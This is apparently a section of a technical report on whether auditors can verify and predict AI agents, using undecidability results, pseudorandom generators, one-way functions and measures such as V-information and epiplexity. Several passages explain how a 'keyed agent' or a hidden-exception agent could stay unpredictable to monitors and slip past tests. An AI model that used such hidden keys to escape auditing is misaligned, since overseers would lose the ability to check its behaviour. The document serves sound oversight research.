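Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build agents whose design guarantees the property they want, instead of verifying arbitrary agents afterwards. Ordinary neural networks do a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed length, so they always stop. If the input has L bits, an auditor could in principle test all 2ᴸ possibilities. A claim form with 40 bits would need about a trillion tests, which is feasible. A prompt of 1,000 tokens holds roughly 17,000 bits, so testing every such prompt is infeasible.

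Their less demanding option is a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a safe default. In the expense agent, a filter could turn every approval above €10,000 into an escalation, so the complete system would never approve such a claim, whatever the model inside it did. Filters are much harder to write for harms that are difficult to define. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time, and agents call their models in loops, so an agent could still approve ten claims of €9,000 that someone had split from a single large one. The loop may also never end, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps.

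Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that the same restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people most want it to solve. This judgement about usefulness may be true, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues, granting that an auditor can check one fixed, finite system, though this may take more resources than anyone has. But an agent that rewrites its own code keeps becoming a different system. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process to show that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next rewrite will preserve a safety property. The paper concludes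 that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. On this view, using a second AI system as supervisor would not help, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own.

This conclusion goes further than the theorem. Suppose the expense agent rewrites its approval rules every month but cannot alter the €10,000 filter. Its behaviour can keep changing indefinitely, but it will never approve a larger claim. The supervisor also doesn't have to be as general as the agent. A developer can require a proof of safety with every rewrite and use a small fixed program to check it, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses measures like these but regards them as sacrifices of some of the agent's generality or some speed of verification. Most auditors would probably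 accept that sacrifice for an agent that handles expense claims.

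## Unpredictability for observers with limited computing time

The argument that a low entropy rate makes prediction easy assumed that an observer who knows an agent's probabilities can also compute forecasts from them. Legg's fixed predictor takes impractically long to do this, but a faster method might still exist. Cryptographers study when no fast method exists, because encryption depends on there being none. An encrypted message often has only one sensible decryption, and the encryption is useful only if nobody without the key can find that decryption in time.

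### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large primes in far less than a second, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) uses the standard definition, which has two conditions.

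1. Some algorithm computes f(x) in polynomial time.
2. Every polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x), for a random x of n bits, has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to the same output.

"Negligible" means eventually smaller than 1/nᶜ for every constant c > 0 as n grows. The algorithm may use randomness, and it succeeds if it finds any input that produces the given output. A function that maps every input to 0 is therefore not one-way, even though its output gives no information about x.

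A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random key into a longer string that looks random. To make "looks random" exact, take a test T, which is any program that reads a string and either accepts or rejects it. The test's distinguishing advantage is

|Pr[T accepts G(key)] − Pr[T accepts coin flips]|,

where both strings have the same length. G is a pseudorandom generator if it is deterministic, runs in polynomial time, and leaves every polynomial-time test with a negligible advantage.

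This is a much stronger requirement than passing a standard set of statistical tests. A linear congruential generator, for example, multiplies a secret number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after division by a third. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues point out in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (1999) that its output passes many standard tests but fails a polynomial-time test that researchers found later. An auditor who ran only the standard tests could mistake an agent that uses such a generator to make decisions for the coin agent.

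Håstad and colleagues prove that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. The proof that generators imply one-way functions is simple. A generator that stretches its key enough is itself a one-way function, because anyone who could recover keys from its output could use them to tell that output from coin flips.

The other direction is easiest when the one-way function f only rearranges the n-bit strings, so that no two inputs share an output. The generator takes a random secret s and a random string r of the same length. It outputs f(s), r, and one extra bit that records whether s has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. Although s and r determine this bit, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that no feasible algorithm can guess it from f(s) and r noticeably better than chance. The output therefore looks random and is one bit longer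 than the input, and repeating the step gives a much longer string. General one-way functions are harder to use because they may map many inputs to the same output, which loses some of the input's randomness.

### Yao's theorem

These definitions are about tests, but auditors usually want forecasts. A generator is next-bit unpredictable if, for every i, no polynomial-time algorithm that reads its first i bits can guess the next bit with probability more than negligibly above one half. By Andrew Yao's 1982 theorem, a generator has this property exactly when it passes every feasible test.

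It is easy to turn a predictor into a test. If an algorithm guesses some bit correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, the test runs that algorithm on the preceding bits and accepts the string if the guess is right. The test accepts a string of coin flips half the time, so its advantage is ε.

Lynn's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* briefly describes the "hybrid argument" needed to turn a test into a predictor. Suppose a test T has an advantage of ε on logs of m decisions.

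1. Define m + 1 kinds of mixed log. In hybrid i, the first i decisions come from the generator and the rest from coin flips. Hybrid 0 is all coin flips, and hybrid m is a genuine log.
2. Let pᵢ be the probability that T accepts hybrid i. Then p₀ and pₘ differ by at least ε. Assume that pₘ is the larger (if it isn't, reverse T's verdicts).
3. The rise from p₀ to pₘ happens over m steps, so in at least one of them, from pᵢ to pᵢ₊₁, the probability rises by ε/m or more.
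4. To predict decision i + 1 from the first i, flip a coin for a candidate decision c, fill the rest of the log with coin flips, and run T on it. If T accepts, guess c. If T rejects, guess the opposite.
5. This guess is right with probability 1/2 + (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ), which is at least 1/2 + ε/m.

To derive the formula in the last step, let q be the probability that T accepts when c is wrong. Since c is right half the time, pᵢ = (pᵢ₊₁ + q)/2. The guess is right if c is right and T accepts, or if c is wrong and T rejects, so it is right with probability pᵢ₊₁/2 + (1 − q)/2. Substituting q = 2pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁ gives the formula.

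For example, suppose an agent flips a coin for each of its first 999 decisions and then chooses the last one so that the total number of approvals is even. A test for evenness accepts every genuine log and half of all coin-flip logs. The first 999 decisions are coin flips, so the acceptance probability stays at one half until the final step, when it jumps to 1. The resulting predictor gets the last decision right every time.

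In the worst case, the test's advantage is spread evenly over the log, so an auditor with a good test may not have a useful predictor. For example, a test with an advantage of 0.1 on a million decisions guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.00001% of the time. This is still enough for the theorem, because a negligible probability multiplied by the length of the log is still negligible.

The theorem also implies that if no feasible forecaster beats chance, no feasible statistic of the log can reveal any regularity. Entropy estimates from block frequencies and every compressor that runs in a reasonable time are feasible tests, so they must give practically the same results for the keyed agent as for the coin agent.

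Agents often have more than two actions. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) restates Yao's theorem for this case. If an agent has eight tools, no feasible test can distinguish its choice from a uniformly random one if and only if no feasible forecaster can predict the next tool with probability more than negligibly above 1/8.

### The keyed agent's million decisions

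For an observer who knows everything about the keyed agent except its 128-bit key, a log of a million decisions has an entropy of 128 bits, or 0.000128 bits per decision. A program of 128 bits (the key) plus a constant (the generator's code) can reproduce the whole log in well under a second.

An observer with unlimited computing time can list all 2¹²⁸ keys and cross out those that don't fit the log so far. Each new decision rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so about 2¹²⁸⁻ⁿ are left after n decisions. About one is left after 128 decisions, and after 148 the chance that any wrong key remains is about one in a million. If the observer always forecasts the decision that most of the remaining keys would produce, each mistake rules out at least half of those keys. The observer therefore makes at most 128 mistakes, and typically about 64.

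A realistic observer can't do this, because trying every key would take a fast machine about 10¹⁹ years. If the generator has no weakness that allows a faster attack, the observer's expected accuracy is 50% to many decimal places, even on the millionth decision. Measured accuracy over a million decisions will vary by chance, falling between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time, as it would for the coin agent.

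An auditor who holds the key runs the generator and predicts every decision.

| Observer | Accuracy for the keyed agent | Accuracy for the coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic computer, no key | 50% | 50% |
| Unlimited computing time, no key | About 99.99% | 50% |
| Realistic computer, with the key | 100% | No key exists |

Access to the agent's source code does not help an observer predict the agent unless it includes the 16-byte key, which makes the agent perfectly predictable. An auditor should therefore ask about secret values separately, since a developer could release all the code and still withhold the key.

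Running the agent on invented cases may not help the auditor either. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali build a keyed function that no observer with limited computing time can tell from a random one, even by choosing which inputs to try. An expense agent could use such a function to decide each claim from its contents and the key. It would always treat a repeated claim the same way, so it would pass an audit that checked only whether a second run matches the first. But even after thousands of test claims, the auditor could predict the decision on a new claim no better than chance.

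The same construction makes the exception agent harder to audit. Suppose it escalates a claim only if the keyed function's output for that claim ends in twenty 0s, which happens for about one claim in a million. Without the key, no feasible method finds such a claim noticeably faster than trying claims at random, because a faster method would distinguish the keyed function from a random one. An auditor who tested a million random claims would still miss the exception almost 40% of the time.

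### What makes the generator secure

The keyed agent's decisions are not random in Kolmogorov's sense, since a short program prints them. Levin notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that checking this takes an unrealistic amount of time, such as the time needed to search exhaustively for the key. Nobody has proved that a faster check is impossible.

Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If it can, one-way functions don't exist, because checking whether a proposed input gives the right output is easy. Håstad and colleagues explain that one-way functions might not exist even if a computer can't solve all such problems in polynomial time, since a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in typical ones. The question was still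 publicly open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on what a solution could mean for encryption.

In practice, therefore, people trust a cryptographic scheme because attacks on it have failed so far. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the announcement doesn't name the affected schemes. The companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A keyed agent that relied on one of those schemes would have been more predictable all along than any auditor had reason to think.

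The definitions of security also describe what happens as keys get longer, so they don't strictly apply to a key of exactly 128 bits. For a fixed length, cryptographers instead state an upper limit on the advantage any test can have within a given running time.

Whether the premise about computing forecasts can hold in general depends on whether one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass describe a 1990 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin about extrapolation, which means reading the start of a program's output and sampling a continuation with the correct probabilities. One-way functions don't exist if and only if feasible observers can extrapolate every polynomial-time program that uses random bits hidden from them. So every fast agent has a fast forecaster if one-way functions don't exist, but if they do, there are fast agents that no feasible observer can forecast with the agent's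 full code but not its hidden random bits.

### Time-limited Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a natural repair is to count only programs that finish quickly. The time-bounded complexity of a string x is

Kᵗ(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t(|x|) steps },

where t gives the number of steps allowed for a string of a given length. The time limit does fix one problem. Programs that run forever no longer get in the way, so an algorithm can compute Kᵗ by running every program up to a certain length for the allowed time.

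However, Kᵗ is still low for the keyed agent's log, because the short program that prints the log also runs quickly. The log is logically shallow for the same reason. Kᵗ is a minimum over all fast programs, and it doesn't include the time needed to find the shortest one. Even an observer who already knows the generator could need 2¹²⁸ attempts to find the right program, which runs in less than a second.

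The time limit also breaks a symmetry between a key and its log. With unlimited time, each provides as much information about the other. Leaving aside the generator's code, describing either one takes 128 bits, and describing the other then takes almost none. Under a realistic time limit, this still works if the key is described first. But someone who has only the log can't extract the key in time, so describing the key after the log takes another 128 bits. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with a proof that this symmetry fails if one-way functions exist.

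The same paper proves a related result about infinite sequences. Without time limits, a gambler can win against a sequence exactly when the sequence is compressible. If one-way functions exist, polynomial-time compressibility no longer determines how fast a polynomial-time gambler can win. So an auditor can't infer that some feasible forecaster will do well from the existence of a short, fast program.

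### The Liu–Pass theorem

Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within time t, is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard on average means that there is a polynomial p such that, for all large n, every polynomial-time algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t that is at least slightly greater than the string's length.

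Liu and Pass use the hardness of Kᵗ to get a one-way function. They define a function f that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for the allowed time, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Computing f is easy, but reversing it means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given string. Anyone who could do that could find the string's complexity by trying every ℓ in turn and taking the smallest one that worked.

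The inputs to f are random programs, while the hardness of Kᵗ concerns random strings. Every n-bit string has a program only slightly longer than n bits, so random programs print each string at least 1/n as often as coin flips would, up to a constant factor. An algorithm that very rarely fails to reverse f therefore rarely fails on random strings. This shows only that f is hard to reverse some of the time, but another theorem of Yao's shows how to turn any such function into a fully one-way function.

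The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs all have low Kᵗ, and almost all random strings have high Kᵗ, so an algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly could distinguish them very well. But an algorithm that is only right on most strings could fail on every output of the generator. For example, the keyed agent's possible logs make up only 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, so an algorithm could get all of them wrong without noticeably lowering its overall success rate.

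Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its key and preserves nearly all the key's entropy. Its outputs are common enough among all strings that an algorithm with few errors must be right about many of them. (The real construction needs these properties only under a condition that holds for some of its keys.)

The same argument shows that approximation is also hard. A trivial estimate of a random string's complexity is its length, and this is nearly always close. Liu and Pass prove that if one-way functions exist, no feasible algorithm comes within a small margin of the true value much more often than this estimate does. Finding the shortest fast program and computing its length are both mildly hard on average under the same condition.

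The theorem is about typical random strings, so it doesn't show that any particular agent's log is hard to compress. But it does imply that an auditor could have a fast method that nearly always finds the shortest fast program only if secure generators don't exist, in which case the keyed agent would not have been a problem. In *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass return to the question of whether worst-case hardness alone would be enough to give one-way functions.

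### Three kinds of computational entropy

Entropy can be redefined for observers with limited computing time in at least three ways. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (Skórski, 2013) names each one after the task the observer has to perform.

- **Compressibility.** A log has high entropy if no feasible compressor can shorten it much in a way that a feasible decompressor can undo.
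- **Indistinguishability.** A log has at least k bits if no feasible test can tell it from something that truly has k bits of entropy.
- **Guessing.** An unknown has at least k bits if no feasible guesser names it with a probability above 2⁻ᵏ.

The last two usually build on min-entropy, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely value. Vadhan (2019), in *Computational Entropy*, shows that when the observer has side information, the natural version of min-entropy is determined by the success rate of the best possible guesser. An agent that approves each case at random with probability 90% has a min-entropy of 0.15 bits per decision and an ordinary entropy of 0.47 bits.

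The definitions can disagree widely. Measured by compressibility or indistinguishability, the keyed agent's log of a million decisions has about a million bits of entropy. Measured by guessing, it has only 128, because a program can always name one log that the generator can produce and be right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Skórski, Golovnev and Pietrzak (2015), in *Condensed Unpredictability*, point out that this makes guessing entropy uninteresting when the guesser has no side information. They also define a version that ignores differences too small for a feasible test to detect, which removes the discrepancy.

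The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent chooses a secret plan and publishes f(plan), where f is one-way and gives every plan a different output. No feasible observer can guess the plan, so its guessing entropy is high. But anyone can check a proposed plan by computing f on it and comparing the result with the published value, so the true plan is easy to tell from any other and the entropy by indistinguishability is practically zero. An overseer couldn't predict this agent's plan but could later confirm that the agent had followed it.

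When an agent chooses one action from a short list, measuring unpredictability by guessing or by indistinguishability gives the same answer. Hu and Vadhan restate a result by Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng about an observer who sees the past and forecasts the next action. Suppose no feasible forecaster is right more than 75% of the time. Then there is a hypothetical agent whose actions are genuinely random and which even an observer with unlimited computing time can predict at most 75% of the time. No feasible test can tell this agent from the real one, so limited computing time has the same practical effect as genuine randomness.

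A second result uses ordinary entropy to separate the two causes of surprise. It compares the true entropy of the next action with the average surprise of the best feasible forecaster, and the difference is the number of bits by which the agent seems more random than it is. For the keyed agent, the row below applies once the past is long enough to determine the key.

| Agent | True entropy of next action | Best feasible forecaster's surprise | Difference |
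|---|---|---|---|
| Coin agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Markov expense agent | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Alternating agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyed agent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The coin and keyed agents look the same to a feasible forecaster. More computing time could in principle remove all the uncertainty about the keyed agent, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about the coin agent. An auditor who measures a surprise of 1 bit per step therefore can't tell from that measurement which kind of agent produced it.

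Hu and Vadhan unify these results by proving that one forecaster can be nearly optimal under several measures of entropy at once, and that its forecasts equal the probabilities of the imaginary random agent. An auditor could therefore look for a single good forecaster without first deciding which of these entropies to report.

The theorem's forecaster depends on how powerful the tests are and how small an error they must detect, and it may need more computing time than the tests do. Its size also grows with the number of possible actions, so the theorem suits an agent that chooses among a few actions far better than one that writes a page of text. Hu and Vadhan prove that if the forecaster has to be optimal for every measure of entropy, its size must grow exponentially with the number of possible actions.

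### Agents that are not ciphers

One objection is that real agents aren't built this way. A company has no reason to make its expense agent follow a hidden key, and developers train language models on patterns that people can mostly recognise. The keyed agent shows that an agent with a low entropy rate can still be hard to predict, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

The objection is reasonable, with two qualifications. First, most language-model software picks each token using pseudorandom numbers, so many real agents contain a small keyed agent. An auditor who records the starting value, or "seed", can remove at least this source of uncertainty. Second, an agent that can run code can call a strong cipher in a line or two, whether or not its builder intended this. That is a reason to look for the behaviour, though it isn't evidence that agents do it.

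More generally, prediction can fail because of much smaller gaps in computing time. Suppose the hidden key had only 40 bits. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would find it in about a second, but one that tests a million would take almost 13 days. An investigator with the faster machine could predict the agent perfectly, while an overseer with the slower one who had to approve each action within a minute would have to guess. Neither a polynomial-time definition nor a list of secure ciphers captures this difference.

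Some theorems about such gaps need no assumption about one-way functions. Skórski considers a quantity that takes about 2ᵏ values, scattered irregularly among a set 2ᶜ times as large. A small program can't learn which values the quantity takes, so to such an observer it seems to have about C more bits of entropy than it does. More generally, dividing an observer's resources by 2ᶜ can raise the entropy they face by C bits, so an observer with a thousandth of the resources could face about ten extra bits. Skórski proves that such quantities exist, using an example chosen to make the gap large.

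A regularity lemma covers every agent, however it works. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, describe the lemma, which Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009. Let g(x) be the probability that an agent approves case x, and choose any collection of tests. Then there is a simple substitute h, built from a number of calls to those tests proportional to 1/ε², such that

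|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every test f in the collection.

No test in the collection can distinguish the agent from the substitute by more than ε. For example, the chess-position agent approves a case if White would win from the corresponding position. Working out whether White would win is too hard for an observer who can only count the pieces, so to that observer the agent may appear to approve at random, with a probability that depends on the piece count.

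The lemma doesn't determine how much noise there will be. If an agent approves everything under €100, an observer who can read the amount on a claim can reproduce its decisions exactly, so none of them look random. Casacuberta and colleagues also warn that learning h from examples can be hard even when the agent's own rule is easy to compute, so the auditor may be unable to find a simple substitute even if one exists.

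Finzi and colleagues discuss an example outside cryptography, chaotic systems. An observer with limited computing time can't forecast such a system's exact state far ahead but can learn how often the system will visit each region of its state space. Similarly, an auditor might be unable to predict some agents' individual actions but still be able to predict how often each kind of action will occur.

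The claim that some very simple agents defeat all feasible forecasters follows from an unproven assumption that most cryptographers accept. For the claim that smaller gaps matter for ordinary agents, theorems show that gaps are possible, but none gives their size for a particular language-model agent. An auditor has to measure the gap by comparing forecasters that have different amounts of computing time but the same traces and the same memory of the past. Cho and colleagues' neural network did better than their short-window estimates on SWE-agent traces, but it also used a longer history, so the improvement can't be attributed to computing alone. If a stronger forecaster improves on a weaker one under equal conditions, the agent was more predictable than it first seemed. If it doesn't, the remaining uncertainty could be real randomness or a regularity that both forecasters missed.

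## Measures defined relative to a chosen observer

V-information and epiplexity include the observer's limits in their definitions. Both start with the set of forecasters the observer can use, then measure the average surprise of the best one.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call the set of forecasters that an observer can use a predictive family, V. Each forecaster f receives side information x, such as the agent's past actions, or receives nothing (written ∅). It returns a probability for every possible outcome y. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any forecaster in the family achieves:

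H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[log₂(1/f[x](y))].

V-information is the amount by which the side information reduces the surprise:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The family must also allow the observer to ignore the side information. If a forecaster in the family gives some set of probabilities after seeing a particular x, the family must include a forecaster that gives those same probabilities for every x and when it sees no x. V-information is therefore never negative.

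In the earlier example, an agent flips a coin for each of two cases and approves the third only if those two decisions differed. If the observer's forecasters can only add up a separate weight for each earlier decision, the V-information is 0 bits. No choice of weights improves the forecast, because an earlier approval by itself makes approval of the third case neither more nor less likely. If the forecasters can also use a table with one entry for each combination of the two earlier decisions, the V-information is 1 bit, and the observer can predict the third decision with certainty.

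If V contains every possible forecaster, H_V equals Shannon's conditional entropy and V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another.

The coefficient of determination, R², which is the share of variance that a linear regression explains, comes from a much smaller family of forecasters. Suppose the outcome is a number, such as the size of a payment, and every forecaster predicts a bell curve with variance one half, centred on a linear function of x. The surprise of an outcome y, in nats, is then (y − centre)² plus a constant, so the best forecaster has the smallest average squared error. That error is Var(Y) without side information and (1 − R²) × Var(Y) with it. The V-information is the difference between the two errors, R² × Var(Y).

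Adding forecasters to a family can lower its V-entropy but never raise it. V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, the rule that no computation on x can increase the Shannon information x carries about y. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with the RSA cipher. An observer with unlimited computing time can recover the original text, so the encrypted and original versions carry the same Shannon information about, say, an opponent's plans. For a family of ordinary language-processing forecasters, the encrypted version carries almost no usable information, so decrypting it increases what they can use.

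Simpler processing can have the same effect. Suppose an expense agent approves a claim when its receipts add up to less than €100, and the available forecasters can only compare one field on the form with a threshold. If 30% of claims reach €100, adding a field with the total raises the V-information to 0.88 bits, the full entropy of the decision. An auditor can therefore make an agent more predictable to a simple monitor by preprocessing the monitor's input.

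V-information is also asymmetric. If h is a one-way function and V contains the feasible forecasters, x carries far more usable information about h(x) than h(x) does about x.

### Estimating V-information from traces

To estimate V-information, an auditor trains one forecaster with the side information and one without it, then compares their average surprise. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of this estimate when the two forecasters are those in the family that best fit N independent examples. The bound has one term that grows with the flexibility of the family and another that depends only on N and on how extreme the forecasts can be. If no forecaster ever gives an action a probability below 1 in 1,000, the second term alone is 0.17 bits for 100,000 examples, at 95% confidence. That is too loose for many audits, and successive steps of a trace are not independent. Measuring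 the surprise on traces kept out of training will usually work better.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used this approach to study how well the text of a product listing predicts an AI agent's decision about it. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, decided whether to select each product in over six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model to predict those decisions, once with the listing text and once without. They did this separately for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The usable information was 0.143 bits higher in the later listings, over 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information usable by people.

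The increase means only that the text made the agent's decisions easier for this family of models to predict, not that the agent selected more products. Since the same agent judged both sets of listings, the change came from its environment. Frey and Ethayarajh also point out that such estimates assume that the training and held-out data come from the same distribution and that training found the best forecaster in the family. Nobody can guarantee the second assumption for a large language model.

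They also use a version of the measure for single cases. The pointwise V-information of a case is

log₂(probability of the actual outcome with side information / probability without it).

This measure can be negative. Suppose an agent escalates 10% of claims, and a forecaster given the text of one claim assigns escalation a probability of only 2%. If the agent escalates that claim, the value is log₂(0.02/0.1), or −2.3 bits. Such cases are good ones for an auditor to read first, because the agent did something that seemed unlikely given the claim's contents.

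### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

V-entropy measures the observer's remaining uncertainty, but not how much the observer had to learn to reduce it to that level. Finzi and colleagues measure both with a two-part code, like the one that split the Markov expense agent's log into about 10 bits of structure and 560 bits of decisions, but they limit the model's running time.

A model here is a program P that can calculate the probability of any log of n symbols, and can also generate logs with those probabilities, within T(n) steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

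|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the whole log, and the average is over the logs that could have occurred. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best model
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))], the surprise that remains when the observer uses that model.

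Their sum is at least the Shannon entropy of X. It is at most n plus a constant, because a very short program can treat the log as coin flips. Allowing more time never increases the sum, although it can increase one of the parts.

The coin agent has a time-bounded entropy of 1 bit per decision and almost no epiplexity. The alternating agent has almost no time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. An agent that follows a long manual of approval rules can have high epiplexity if the log is long enough that encoding the rules shortens its total description.

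Suppose the observer of the exception agent can see each case, and the rule for the exception takes 100 bits to write down. Without the rule, a model that gives each case a one-in-a-million chance of escalation accumulates about 21 bits of surprise per million cases. Including the rule shortens the total description only after about five million cases. In a log of one million, the best model under this definition therefore leaves the exception out, even though an auditor might care about it more than anything else in the log.

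### Pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity

The keyed agent has very little Shannon entropy and a short, fast program. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nevertheless close to the maximum. If a pseudorandom generator stretches a random key into n bits, and no feasible test has an advantage above ε, then for polynomial time limits

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

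where c is a constant. For a secure generator, nε is negligible. The output therefore contains nearly n bits of apparent randomness and almost no structure that a feasible observer could learn.

The proof turns any good model into a test.

1. Take a fast program P that assigns probabilities to logs. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ logs can have a probability of 2ᵗ⁻ⁿ or more.
2. Coin flips therefore produce one of these logs with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ.
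3. Checking whether P gives a log that much probability is a feasible test. The generator's output must pass it about as rarely as coin flips do, so with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε.
4. Adding up these probabilities for t from 1 to n shows that P can save at most about 1 + nε bits on average, compared with the n bits that coin flips need.
5. A model that treats the log as coin flips has a total length of at most n + c. The best model can't exceed that total, and its surprise is already close to n, so its own length must be close to constant.

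The theorem averages over all possible keys. For one fixed key, the time-bounded entropy would be 0, because the best program would contain the key. Like time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the definition doesn't count the time needed to find that program.

Finzi and colleagues make a similar criticism of V-entropy, which limits the time a forecaster takes to run but not the time needed to find it. If V contains every program that runs within a second, one of them contains the keyed agent's key, and the V-entropy is 0. Epiplexity partly avoids this, since a program must either store the information it needs, which makes it longer, or learn it while running, which takes time. But a key is so short that storing it adds almost nothing to the program's length. An auditor can avoid the problem with either measure by treating the key as random, or by counting only forecasters that a particular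 training method can reach. Finzi and colleagues mention this kind of restriction as a possible variant of their definition.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a simulator's output can contain a lot of structure for a learner who sees only the output. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the remaining epiplexity can fall sharply. Similarly, if an agent has a long manual of rules, an auditor who has the manual should have little left to learn.

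### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Storing all its weights would usually take far more bits than the network has learned, so both of their methods describe the training process.

**Prequential coding** encodes each piece of training data with the current model and then trains the model on it. The receiver does the same and so ends up with an identical model. The code describes the data as well as the model, so the estimate subtracts the surprise that the final model would have had on the same data:

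epiplexity ≈ Σ (surprise at the time − surprise under the final model).

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a forecaster's loss on an agent's log falls in a straight line from 1 bit per decision to 0.6 over the first 100,000 decisions, and then stays there for 900,000 more. The area is 20,000 bits. The time-bounded entropy of a new log of a million decisions would be about 600,000 bits.

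This method needs only an ordinary training run, but it isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't necessarily an upper bound on anything. It also relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Requential Coding* that the subtraction doesn't correspond to any actual way of compressing and recovering the model.

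**Requential coding** does correspond to one. It uses two models, a teacher that trains on the real data and a student whose description length the researcher wants to know.

1. The student generates a numbered series of possible training batches from its own distribution, using random numbers from a known seed.
2. A selection rule accepts one of these batches, in such a way that accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution.
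3. The code records the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on it.

Anyone with the seed, the student's starting point and the list of numbers can repeat the training and recover the student exactly, without the teacher. If the teacher's distribution is Q and the student's is P, each number takes about

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) bits,

which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives approval a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, this comes to 0.53 bits per decision. Once the student has reached 0.85, it is down to 0.016 bits. A prequential code would still spend at least 0.47 bits on every decision, because it has to record what the agent actually did.

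According to Qiu and colleagues, measuring the code's length takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training if the teacher and student have the same design. In Finzi and colleagues' experiments, prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones, but the two ranked similar datasets in much the same order.

### An experiment with cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the measures on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of 0s and 1s in which one of 256 possible rules determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The starting row completely determines the final row, so the Shannon conditional entropy is zero for every rule.

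| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached its best loss | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow and continuing | Medium | High |

In another experiment, models had to predict the state of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, with between 0 and 5 of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows, and the loss eventually settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. But the computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h. Epiplexity also increased, because the models had to learn to work backwards to the hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never does.

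More computation can also reveal that an agent is simpler than it seemed. When the task was to predict 64 steps of rule 54, models that gave the answer directly learned more structure as their computing budgets grew. Above a certain budget, a model that wrote out every fourth state before the answer suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. This model had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Models that divided the task into only two, four or eight stages had no advantage over direct prediction.

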